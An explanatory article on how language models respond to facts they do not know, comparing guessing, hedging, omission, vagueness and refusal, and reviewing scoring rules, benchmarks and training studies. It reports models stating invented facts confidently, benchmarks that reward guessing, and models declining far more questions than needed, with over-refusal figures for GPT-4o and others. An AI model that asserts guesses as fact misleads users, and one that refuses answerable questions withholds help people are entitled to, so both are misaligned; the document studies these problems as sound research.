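# When a language model does not know a fact: refusing, hedging or answering

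## The choices open to a model that is unsure of a fact

A large language model writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of existing writing and picks up facts in the process. It learns common facts, such as the capital of France, much more reliably than obscure ones, such as the birth year of a minor scientist. But it can state a wrong year as fluently and confidently as a right one. Researchers call such errors hallucinations.

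A model that is unsure of a year can give one that may be wrong, give one but flag it as doubtful, leave it out, name only the century, or decline to answer. Developers can train a model towards any of these. It is still unclear which one they should train for, partly because the usual scoring methods favour different choices.

Claims about what a model "knows" need a test. In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked a model the same short question five times, with random sampling on, and counted the fact as unknown to that model only if all five answers were wrong. This standard is generous, since one lucky guess in five makes a fact "known".

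### One biography, five answers

Suppose a user asks a model who Ilse Brandvik was. Brandvik is an invented scientist whose whole biography is that she was a botanist, came from Norway, was born in 1908 and taught at the University of Oslo. The model knows the first two facts but not the last two.

The model might guess: "Ilse Brandvik was a botanist. She came from Norway. She was born in 1911. She taught at the University of Bergen." This gives the reader every kind of fact they wanted, but two of the four statements are wrong, and the wording doesn't show which. The error about Bergen is harder to spot because a Norwegian botanist could plausibly teach there. Guessing still has some merit, because this would have been the best answer if both guesses had been right.

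Models that are unsure of a fact mostly answer without hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), asking each question once in full and once with the key name removed. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge, such as "I think" or "might", to mark the claim as uncertain. Hedges were also a poor guide to which answers were wrong, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong but so were 40% of unhedged ones.

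With a hedge, the third and fourth sentences become "I am not sure when she was born or where she taught." The reader still gets the two correct facts and learns what to look up. A softer version, "I think she was born in 1911, but I am not certain", gives the guess with a warning, and a guess that is three years off may still help someone searching parish records. Hedges add words and take up the reader's attention, and they can be too broad. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) accept a hedge about a person's birthday but treat "I am not sure about her early life" as too broad, because it casts doubt on a whole period without naming any detail.

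A model that leaves out the fact it is unsure of gives the shortest useful answer, such as "Ilse Brandvik was a botanist. She came from Norway." Everything in this answer is true, but the reader cannot tell whether the model did not know her birth year or knew it and left it out, and so does not know there is anything to check.

A model can make a vaguer claim that keeps part of the detail, such as "She was born in the early twentieth century" or "She taught at a university." Both statements are true and informative, but they hide the model's doubt, as omission does. A claim can also be so vague that it is safe but tells the reader almost nothing, such as "She was born."

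In a full refusal, the model gives no part of the answer, so the reader here avoids two errors but also loses two facts that the model had. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), a study of what to train models on, used the wording "I'm sorry, I don't know much about" followed by the name. When the question asks for a single fact, such as when Brandvik was born, refusing loses only a guess. More is lost in longer answers, which mix correct and incorrect claims. Many papers call refusal abstention, and the survey *Know Your Limits* (2025), by Wen, Yao and colleagues, also uses that word for partial forms such as expressing uncertainty.

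### Scoring the answers

A claim is one checkable piece of information, and each sentence of the Brandvik biography contains exactly one. Factual precision is the percentage of claims stated as fact that are correct. Completeness, which most papers call recall, is the percentage of the wanted correct claims that the answer contains. The five answers score as follows when four claims are wanted.

| Answer | Claims stated as fact | Correct | Factual precision | Completeness |
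|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident guess | 4 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Hedge | 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Omission | 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Vaguer claim | 4 | 4 | 100% | 50%, more with partial credit |
| Full refusal | 0 | 0 | undefined (0 ÷ 0) | 0% |

Hedging a claim earns the same score as omitting it if the scoring method leaves hedged claims out of the count, as the precision formula in Yang and colleagues' *LoGU* does. Few readers, however, would call the two answers the same.

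Scoring a vaguer answer requires deciding how much partial credit it gets. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) measures the information in a claim by how much it narrows down the people it could describe. The score is 1 − log(number of people who fit the claim) / log(number of all people). Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores about 0.39 and "born in England" about 0.28, so the vaguer claim keeps roughly seven tenths of the information. If Brandvik's two vague sentences each kept half, the completeness of that answer would rise from 50% to 75%.

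Precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true, is undefined for a refusal that makes no claims. A model that refuses every request never makes a false statement, but it is useless. The way a scorer treats empty answers can greatly change the result. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested a model whose training had shrunk its answers to almost nothing. On one set of instructions, the same answers had a precision of 0.101 if those with no claims scored zero, and 0.781 if those were left out of the average.

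Precision and completeness measure what an answer asserts. Two further measures concern how much confidence it shows. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the claims turn out right: if a model attaches "70% sure" to a hundred claims, about seventy should be true. Faithfulness is agreement between stated confidence and the model's own internal confidence, whether or not the claim is true. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define it, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

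faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|,

where the average runs over the claims in an answer. Decisiveness is the probability that someone would give a claim judging only by its wording. To estimate confidence, they sample twenty more answers to the same question and take the share that do not contradict the claim.

Suppose twelve of twenty repeat answers contradict the year 1911 for Brandvik's birth. The model's confidence in 1911 is then 0.4. A flat statement has a decisiveness of 1, which is 0.6 above the confidence, so its faithfulness is 0.4. "I think it was 1911, but I am not sure" might have a decisiveness of 0.5, which would raise faithfulness to 0.9. Neither calculation uses the true year. If all twenty repeats gave 1911, the flat statement would be perfectly faithful even if the year were wrong, and enough such errors would leave the model badly calibrated.

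### Splitting a long answer into claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard way of grading biographies written by language models. It found that 40% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote mixed supported and unsupported information. Grading whole sentences would have meant either failing all of those or adding a category for partly supported sentences.

Researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Another model drafted a list of the claims in each biography, and human annotators revised it. The final lists averaged between 26 and 41 claims, depending on the system. A second group of annotators compared every claim with English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. A biography's score is the share of all its claims that were marked supported, and a system's score is the average over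 the biographies it wrote, leaving out refusals. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

Human checking cost about four dollars per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version. A program retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and uses a language model to judge whether the claim is true. The best version's overall score for a system was within two percentage points of the human score. It was less reliable on single claims, where errors in opposite directions can't cancel out as they do in an average.

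The method assumes that support for a claim is never debatable, that all claims matter equally, and that the reference text does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues point out that it also measures only precision. For example, a biography of Mary I of England scored high on precision but left out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. In their automatic tests, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 made about 61 claims per biography, compared with ChatGPT's 37, and refused slightly less often. They therefore recommend publishing the refusal rate and the number of claims alongside the score.

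Completeness is harder to automate, since someone has to decide which facts belong in the answer. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) extract a list of facts from retrieved documents and have a language model rate each for relevance and for how central it is to the subject. They then count how much of the list an answer covers, and can weight the facts by those ratings. If Brandvik's profession and country counted twice as much as her birth year and university, the omission answer would score 67% for completeness instead of 50%.

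Any such score depends heavily on the reference used to check the claims. "Not supported" means only that the checker found no support, which is weaker than "false". Amatya and colleagues took biography claims that a web search had supported and checked them against the subject's Wikipedia article, where they found support for only two fifths. Changing the reference this way moved precision by about twenty points for the models that answered at length, more than any change of training method did.

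### Why biographies, and what they may hide

Biographies suit this kind of testing well because they consist of specific statements that are true or false, such as dates, places and posts. Wikipedia has reasonably consistent articles on many people, across nationalities and professions. Researchers can also vary how much a model is likely to know by choosing more or less famous subjects. In the tests by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known subjects to 16% for the rarest.

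A model can also choose how much to write. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found that longer answers have lower precision, mainly because the model runs out of facts it knows reliably and keeps writing. A biography has no natural stopping point, so a model writing one will eventually go beyond what it knows.

These conveniences are also grounds for suspicion. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *WildHallucinations*, collected 7,917 names of people, places, products and other things from real conversations with chatbots, and 52% of them had no Wikipedia page. They tested fifteen models of that period and found people a harder subject than geography or computing. GPT-3.5 scored 80% on people and 92% on geography; the smaller Mistral-7B scored 59% and 85%. Results from biographies may therefore overstate how often a model ought to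 hedge elsewhere. (The same tests show refusal flattering a score. Claude 3 Haiku declined 27% of requests, more than any other model, and came top for precision. Once a refusal scored zero, as did any answer containing an error, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 led instead.)

A model trained on biographies could learn a crude habit, such as hedging the dates whenever a name looks unfamiliar, because nearly every biography includes a birth date, a birthplace and an occupation. That habit would work well on other biographies but would help little with a disease or the plot of a novel, where the doubtful details are of other kinds. According to Amatya and colleagues, FActScore's procedure for extracting claims is also specific to biographies and does not carry over to other subjects.

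### Three ways to train the behaviour

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example replies. Developers collect requests paired with these replies, such as a request for Brandvik's biography and a reply that includes "I am not sure when she was born". Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make each word of the reply more probable given the words before it. This teaches the model to hedge, but because the examples include no bad hedges, it gives only indirect guidance on when not to hedge.

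Preference training adds examples of bad answers. In its most common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), each request comes with a better and a worse answer. For example, the better answer might hedge Brandvik's birth year, while the worse one gives it as 1911 without hedging and hedges her profession, which the model knows. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. A constant in the formula controls how far the new model may drift from that copy.

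In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on how answers are scored. KnowRL, one method that Amatya and colleagues examined, gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so declining scores higher than answering wrongly.

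Researchers rebuilt five published methods, including KnowRL, on one model with 8 billion weights. Two of the methods learn from fixed sets of rated answers and three use reinforcement learning. On shared tests, none substantially improved on the model they started from, and the choice between the two families made little difference. The training runs were shorter than the original ones and the model was small, so the result does not show that such training cannot work. Still, it is a reason to read a published gain in precision alongside the length of the answers and the number of refusals.

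## When a scoring rule rewards guessing

KnowRL gives a model a point for declining to answer, but most tests of language models give no points for it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a main reason why models still guess. They claim that learning to predict text leaves a model with false guesses about rare facts, and that the usual tests then give developers a reason to leave the guessing in. Their *Nature* article grew out of a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025).

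### Why rare facts come out wrong

For the preprint, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model of the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. The same model would rarely misspell a common word, because spelling follows patterns that recur across millions of sentences. Nothing in a person's name predicts their birthday, so a model that hasn't been given the date can't work it out.

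The number of such dates a model is missing can be estimated from its training text. Suppose the text contains 1,000 sentences that each state someone's birthday, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If any one of those 200 were removed, the remaining 999 would not contain the same fact. So a new sentence stating someone's birthday would have roughly a one in five chance of being about a person whose birthday the text had never mentioned. The estimate goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing.

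Facts seen once matter mainly because their share indicates how many facts the model never saw. A model may well remember a birthday it read once, but the errors in the proof come from birthdays it never read.

A model trained only to predict text will produce a date even for a birthday missing from its training data, because sentences that begin "She was born on" nearly always continue with a date. The supplement to the *Nature* article shows why that date is almost certainly wrong. Training did not depend on the missing birthday, so we can treat the birthday as if it were picked at random after training ended. Whatever date the model gives therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

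Kalai and colleagues derive this from a more general result that links writing true statements to recognising them. They consider an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, sorted by whether the model gives each a probability above a certain cutoff. The model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate in this sorting. For birthdays the model has not read, the sorting is no better than a coin toss. Doubling that error rate of one half means that nearly every date the model writes is wrong.

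For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the full bound, which holds with 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose fact appears only once, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in its training text. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the two middle terms subtract about two percentage points, so a model with a δ of zero would get at least 18% of birthdays wrong.

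The δ term leaves room for a model that makes no errors. A model that answers everything with "I don't know" makes none, but it no longer writes like its training text, so its δ is large and the bound no longer implies any errors. The preprint's example of a system that never hallucinates is a database of answers joined to a calculator, which responds "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem covers models that have only been trained to predict text, and later training can in principle remove the errors.

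The bound also covers only one source of error. Country capitals appear so often in training data that the bound falls to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But books and articles also tend to be mentioned in several places, and models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from how a neural network stores information from its training data.

### What accuracy rewards

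After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further and compare versions on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks report accuracy, the percentage of all questions answered correctly, so a right answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. If a model has probability p of being right, a guess scores p points on average, which is better than declining whenever p is above zero. A model that guessed 3,650 unknown birthdays at random would, on average, score ten points more than a model that answered "I don't know" each time, and would also make 3,640 false statements.

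Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten prominent benchmarks in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers out of ten. Its instructions assign a 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 to a fair one with problems such as factual errors, so a wrong guess may still score higher than "I don't know".

Wei and colleagues had tried to avoid this in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Their benchmark, SimpleQA, has 4,326 short factual questions and grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They describe an ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as it can and doesn't attempt those it is unsure of. But developers often quote only the share of correct answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the preprint for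 general readers, shows how much that leaves out by comparing two of the company's own models. The last row of the table gives the scores the two models would get if one point were deducted for each error.

| SimpleQA result, per 100 questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Declined | 52 | 1 |
| Right minus wrong | −4 | −51 |

The older o4-mini scores two percentage points higher on accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini. It answered 51 more questions in every hundred, getting two more right and 49 more wrong. Deducting just a twentieth of a point per error is enough to put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. A rerun for the *Nature* article showed the same pattern with somewhat different figures. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong.

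The comparison also counts a little against the argument, since OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini despite its lower accuracy. Kalai and colleagues show convincingly that the usual scoring favours guessing. Their claim that this scoring is what keeps models guessing is a plausible inference from how developers choose between versions, but they have no experiment in which changing a leaderboard's scoring changed how a company trained its model.

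### The confidence at which answering pays

The obvious remedy is to take points off for errors, as some school examinations do. Let a right answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0, and an error cost t/(1 − t), where t is a number between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering. This beats declining when it is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t turns that condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and the term −pt then appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves p > t. The model should answer only when its chance of being right is greater than t.

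The examiner can thus choose a threshold and calculate the penalty from it. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3 (the preprint mistakenly prints 2), and 0.9 gives 9. The table shows the expected score from answering at three levels of confidence.

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
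| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

When the figure is negative, declining is better than answering. At a threshold of 0.9, even a model that is 80% sure should decline.

An examiner can set the same threshold without negative marks by giving t points for "I don't know" and nothing for an error. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to explain. If declining earns 75% of the credit, a guess is worth making only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Other reward schemes convert in the same way. KnowRL gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for declining and −1 for an error. Subtracting 1 from each gives 1, 0 and −2, so KnowRL trains a model to answer when it is more than two-thirds sure.

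The right threshold for answering depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, but a made-up weight limit for a lift could kill someone. One fixed penalty for wrong answers can't suit both cases, and a model that isn't given the penalty can't adjust to it.

### Putting the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open-rubric evaluation. For example, the question might say that a right answer earns 1 point, an error 0 and "I don't know" 0.75. A closed rubric gives only the question. The researchers argue that no single model can be best for everyone when the penalty for errors is unstated, because higher penalties favour models that abstain more often. If the question states the penalty, one model can adjust how readily it answers. They want scoring rules added to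 existing benchmarks because they think developers will give little attention to a separate hallucination test when dozens of others reward guessing.

The proposal also allows a test of self-knowledge that doesn't require the model to state its confidence as a number. The desired result, which the preprint calls behavioural calibration, is that at each stated threshold the model answers the questions where its chance of being right is above the threshold and declines the rest. At a threshold of 0.75, more than three quarters of such a model's answers should be right.

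For *Nature*, the researchers ran SimpleQA on four leading models in February 2026. They asked every question with no scoring rule, and again with stated rules that set penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. To try to cut errors, they also had each model answer twice and judge whether its answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood; if not, the reply became "I don't know". In the table, the figure before each arrow is the average score without this check, and the figure after it is the score with the check.

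| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

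The first column of scores is the researchers' main evidence. The check removed many errors. The error rate, which is accuracy minus the penalised score, fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. But accuracy also fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. When the rule was stated, the check improved every score.

However, one column makes the proposal look better than it is. When the stated rule was plain accuracy, there was no reason to decline, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers. The small gains in that column come from this different procedure, so they don't show that declining had stopped reducing accuracy.

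Even without the check, stating the rule raised Grok's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18 when each error carried a one-point penalty. Claude's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, because it had been declining many questions by default.

GPT-5-thinking-mini, which the article calls GPT-5-mini, changed the most. When told to make its best guess, it declined 1.5% of questions instead of 63.2%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when free to decline, which indicates that it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

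When wrong answers carried higher penalties, all four leading models answered far too often, although all but one declined more as the threshold rose. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model had a negative score without the check, so declining all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers given were right, although the rule made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

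### Whether models can follow a threshold

A model could miss a stated threshold because it has no usable sense of its own confidence, or because it has one and applies it badly. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, ran a four-stage experiment that helps to distinguish between these two explanations. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Most of these models are older than those in the *Nature* experiment, and the prompts asked for only a number, with no reasoning first.

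In the first stage, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its choice, then used a separate 1,000 questions to rescale these probabilities to match how often the model was right. GPT-4o got 63.7% right.

The second stage added a fifth option, for declining, and GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time. Its confidence from the first stage predicted which questions it would decline about ten times more strongly than the question's difficulty, its topic, or how easily relevant text could be found in Wikipedia. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at about 77% confidence. By the formula above, it acted as though the penalty for an error were a little over three points.

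This caution reduced GPT-4o's right answers from 637 to 300 and its wrong answers from 363 to 134. Losing 337 right answers to avoid 229 errors is worthwhile only if an error does about one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. The prompt was partly responsible, since it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry, although every question did have a correct option.

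For the third stage the researchers intervened inside Gemma. They averaged its internal activity over 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to declining, and subtracted the average over 25 where that preference was weak. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. Gemma declined 28.2% of these without intervention, 66.5% when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. So a signal inside the model drives refusal. That signal may not be purely confidence, because the researchers chose the two sets of questions by comparing the model's confidence in an answer with how strongly it favoured declining, so the difference may also contain some readiness to decline. In their statistical breakdown, shifts in confidence account for 67% of the effect, and a change in how the model acted on its confidence accounts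 for 26%.

The last stage comes closest to an open rubric. The prompt told the model to answer if it was more than T% confident and otherwise to pass the question on, with T running from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. Refusals rose with T, as they should, but did not follow the threshold closely. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it should have kept answering until T reached 80, but it was already declining half the time when T was about 46. Raising T by ten points increased the accuracy of the answers it gave by only about one percentage point.

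Gemma barely reacted to the same prompt, declining fewer than 5% of questions until T reached 80. The researchers had another model write twenty paraphrases of the prompt and kept the one that worked best. With that wording, Gemma did respond to the threshold. Whether a model follows a stated rule can evidently depend on wording that would make no difference to a person.

Together, the two studies suggest that models have a usable signal of their own uncertainty and can adjust to a stated penalty, but only roughly, and they don't all err in the same direction. GPT-4o declined too often on multiple-choice questions, while the four models in the *Nature* experiment answered too often when they had to produce a name or date themselves. The tasks and prompts differ too much for this to be evidence of a trend over time.

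Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its own earlier answer and asked it to rate the chance that the answer was right, on a ten-step verbal scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than the model's probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, and correlated only weakly with them (0.3 to 0.4). The ratings still helped to predict which questions a model would decline, in all four models. A model's stated confidence can therefore differ from its probabilities, and a developer who wants honest hedges has to decide which of the two a hedge should express.

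### What the rule does with a hedge

The threshold rule determines when a model should refuse, but it does not reward hedging. Suppose a model is 40% confident that Ilse Brandvik was born in 1911, when she was actually born in 1908. "She was born in 1911" receives the full penalty. "I think she was born in 1911, but I am not certain" receives the same penalty if the grader checks only the year. Had 1911 been right, both sentences would have earned one point. Since adding "I think" never changes the score, training on this rule does not encourage a model to hedge or teach it which claims to hedge.

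A confidence threshold loses information both above and below it. If the threshold is 0.5, a model should state a fact flatly whether it is 51% or 99% sure, so the reader can't tell these cases apart. At 49% it should give no answer, even if a year it doubted would have given the reader somewhere to start.

The rule is also harder to apply to longer answers. The preprint suggests treating a biography with one or more falsehoods as an error, though it notes that counting degrees of error would be natural. Suppose a model is 90% sure of each of four facts about Brandvik, and that errors in them are independent. The chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. At a threshold of 0.75, the model should refuse to write the biography, even though each fact on its own is above the threshold. Applying the rule to each claim separately solves that problem, but then, as with factual precision,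 admitting doubt about the birth year scores no higher than leaving it out.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately simplified by dividing answers into correct, incorrect and declined, and would like benchmarks to handle phrases such as "I would guess".

A score for stated probabilities shows how that could work. Let the model give an answer together with a confidence c between 0 and 1, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then set

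score = y − (y − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. An unhedged answer, with c = 1, earns 1 if right and −1 if wrong, as under the threshold rule with t = 0.5. An answer with c = 0 earns 0 either way, the same as declining. Values of c between 0 and 1 earn scores between these two cases.

This rule also gives the highest expected score when the model's stated confidence c equals the probability p that its answer is right. The expected score is 2pc − c², which equals p² − (p − c)². The term (p − c)² is zero when c = p, and overstating or understating confidence makes it larger, which lowers the expected score. The table compares the three choices.

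| Chance of being right | Flat statement | Declining | Hedge with the true confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.80 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 40% | −0.20 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

For Brandvik's birth year, at 40%, the hedged guess is now better than both alternatives. Since 1911 is wrong, the model would lose 0.16 of a point for the hedged answer and a full point for the unhedged one. Hedging a fact that the model is 95% sure of gains almost nothing, so the rule gives little reward for adding "I think" to every answer. The logarithmic score, which some researchers use as a training reward, also favours honest probabilities but sets no upper limit on the penalty for a confident error.

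A model can state its confidence in words instead of a number. An earlier example put the decisiveness of "I think it was 1911, but I am not sure" at 0.5. Using that as c gives an expected score of 0.15, against 0.16 for an accurate statement of 40%, so rough wording lowers the score only slightly. Agreeing on what such phrases mean is harder, since any error in translating them into numbers becomes an error in the score.

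Some benchmarks report only calibration error. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect result on that measure by answering every question wrongly and stating 0% confidence each time. Such a model earns nothing under the combined score, because the formula includes accuracy as well as confidence.

The formula has a weakness, which is that even a very unsure guess scores slightly better on average than no answer. A guess at a birthday with an honest confidence of 1/365 still has a tiny positive expected score, and the preprint gives "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th" as an example of how unnatural that would sound. A fixed penalty for each guess would solve this. With a penalty of 0.04, for instance, a hedged guess scores better than no answer only when p² is above 0.04, that is, when the model is more than 20% sure. The penalty accounts for the reader's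 time and for the risk that the reader will remember the date and forget the doubt. Kalai and colleagues think that risk is serious enough that, in many applications, withholding a low-confidence answer may be better than giving it to people who disregard the warning.

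## Why models invent facts about people they barely know

Scoring rules may explain why developers tolerate guessing, but not why one model makes up a missing birth year while another declines to give one. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the difference to the fine-tuning examples that ask about things the model barely knows. They say the answers in those examples become the model's fallback, which it uses whenever a user asks about something else it doesn't know.

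Suppose a model's training examples include a biography of an obscure botanist that gives her birth year and university. The model has not learned either detail, and memorising them would take many repetitions. It can learn much sooner that such answers contain a plausible year and university, so it supplies both when someone later asks about a little-known person such as Ilse Brandvik. If the example had contained "I am not sure when she was born", the model would have learned to write that instead.

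The fallback is the probability distribution over answers that has the lowest total training loss on the unfamiliar examples, among all distributions that ignore the question. When the model learns by imitation, this distribution matches the mix of answers in those examples. If 30% of those answers are "I don't know", the fallback gives "I don't know" a probability of 30%.

### Changing the fallback on purpose

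Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, an early open-weight model, by changing only the answers to unfamiliar examples. They began with MMLU, a set of exam questions with options A to D. A question counted as unfamiliar if the model, before fine-tuning, gave the correct option a probability below about 70%. In one version of the training data, they spread the answers to unfamiliar questions evenly over the four letters, and in the other they split them evenly between B and C.

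Both fine-tuned models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even split over the four letters. The second model's probabilities approached 50% for B and 50% for C, even on questions where the right answer was A or D.

The next test used TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with short answers. A question counted as unfamiliar if more than six of twelve sampled answers were wrong. A model trained on the true answers to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second model, trained on "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions, instead answered "I don't know" more often as familiarity fell. A third was trained on "I don't know" just as often, but for randomly chosen questions, and its refusal rate did not change with familiarity.

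The third model matters most for anyone who wants a model to refuse the right questions. Adding refusals to the training data makes a model refuse more often, but it learns which questions to refuse only if the refusals are paired with questions that this particular model can't answer. A dataset built around what one model doesn't know could therefore teach another to refuse questions it can answer.

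Reinforcement learning had the same effect. The researchers gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for declining. When declining also scored −3, a blind guess among four options was better, since it scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, and the models guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining scored 0, answering was worthwhile only above 60% confidence, and the models declined unfamiliar questions. All of them had already learned to decline some of the time, so they only had to learn which questions to decline.

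### Biographies and plots

Replacing a one-word answer with "I don't know" is easy, but a biography needs careful rewriting because only some of its claims are familiar to the model. Reinforcement learning avoids this rewriting but requires a way to score each biography the model produces. FActScore, the automatic claim checker, was too slow and expensive to run throughout training, so Kang and colleagues trained a second language model, called a reward model, to predict its results.

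Reward models also have a default rating for unfamiliar answers. In a further test on quiz and exam questions, reward models rated unfamiliar answers as correct if the unfamiliar examples they were trained on were all correct, and as wrong if those examples were all wrong. Accepting a false claim does more damage than rejecting a true one. With +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one, a reward model that accepts an invented university rewards the writing model for inventing more of them, while one that rejects a real university only makes the biography shorter.

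The researchers therefore wanted a reward model that would treat unfamiliar claims as doubtful. They built it on Llama 2 7B and trained it on answers generated by Llama 2 7B, so the claims unfamiliar to the reward model were mostly made up. For comparison, they trained another reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, which could include true claims that Llama 2 7B had not learned.

The experiment tested biographies of 5,000 people and summaries of 4,795 books and films. None of these people or titles were in the training data. The table gives the share of claims that FActScore marked as true.

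| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the first sentence of Wikipedia articles | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama's own answers | 64% | 80% |

The model in the last row made at least as many true claims as the one in the first row and far fewer false ones, so it did not gain precision merely by writing less. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the imitating model described a small yellow dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. The model in the last row called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which correctly mentioned the puppets. It fell back on a vaguer answer, with no hedge to show the reader that details were missing.

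The better reward model may have benefited from familiar wording as well as from low scores on unfamiliar claims, because Llama's own answers resemble the text it later had to score more closely than GPT-3.5's do. The plot results also don't measure transfer between tasks, because the models learned each task separately.

### New facts can damage old ones

Kang and colleagues' account concerns questions the model can't answer. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that fine-tuning on unfamiliar examples can also make a model worse on facts it already knew.

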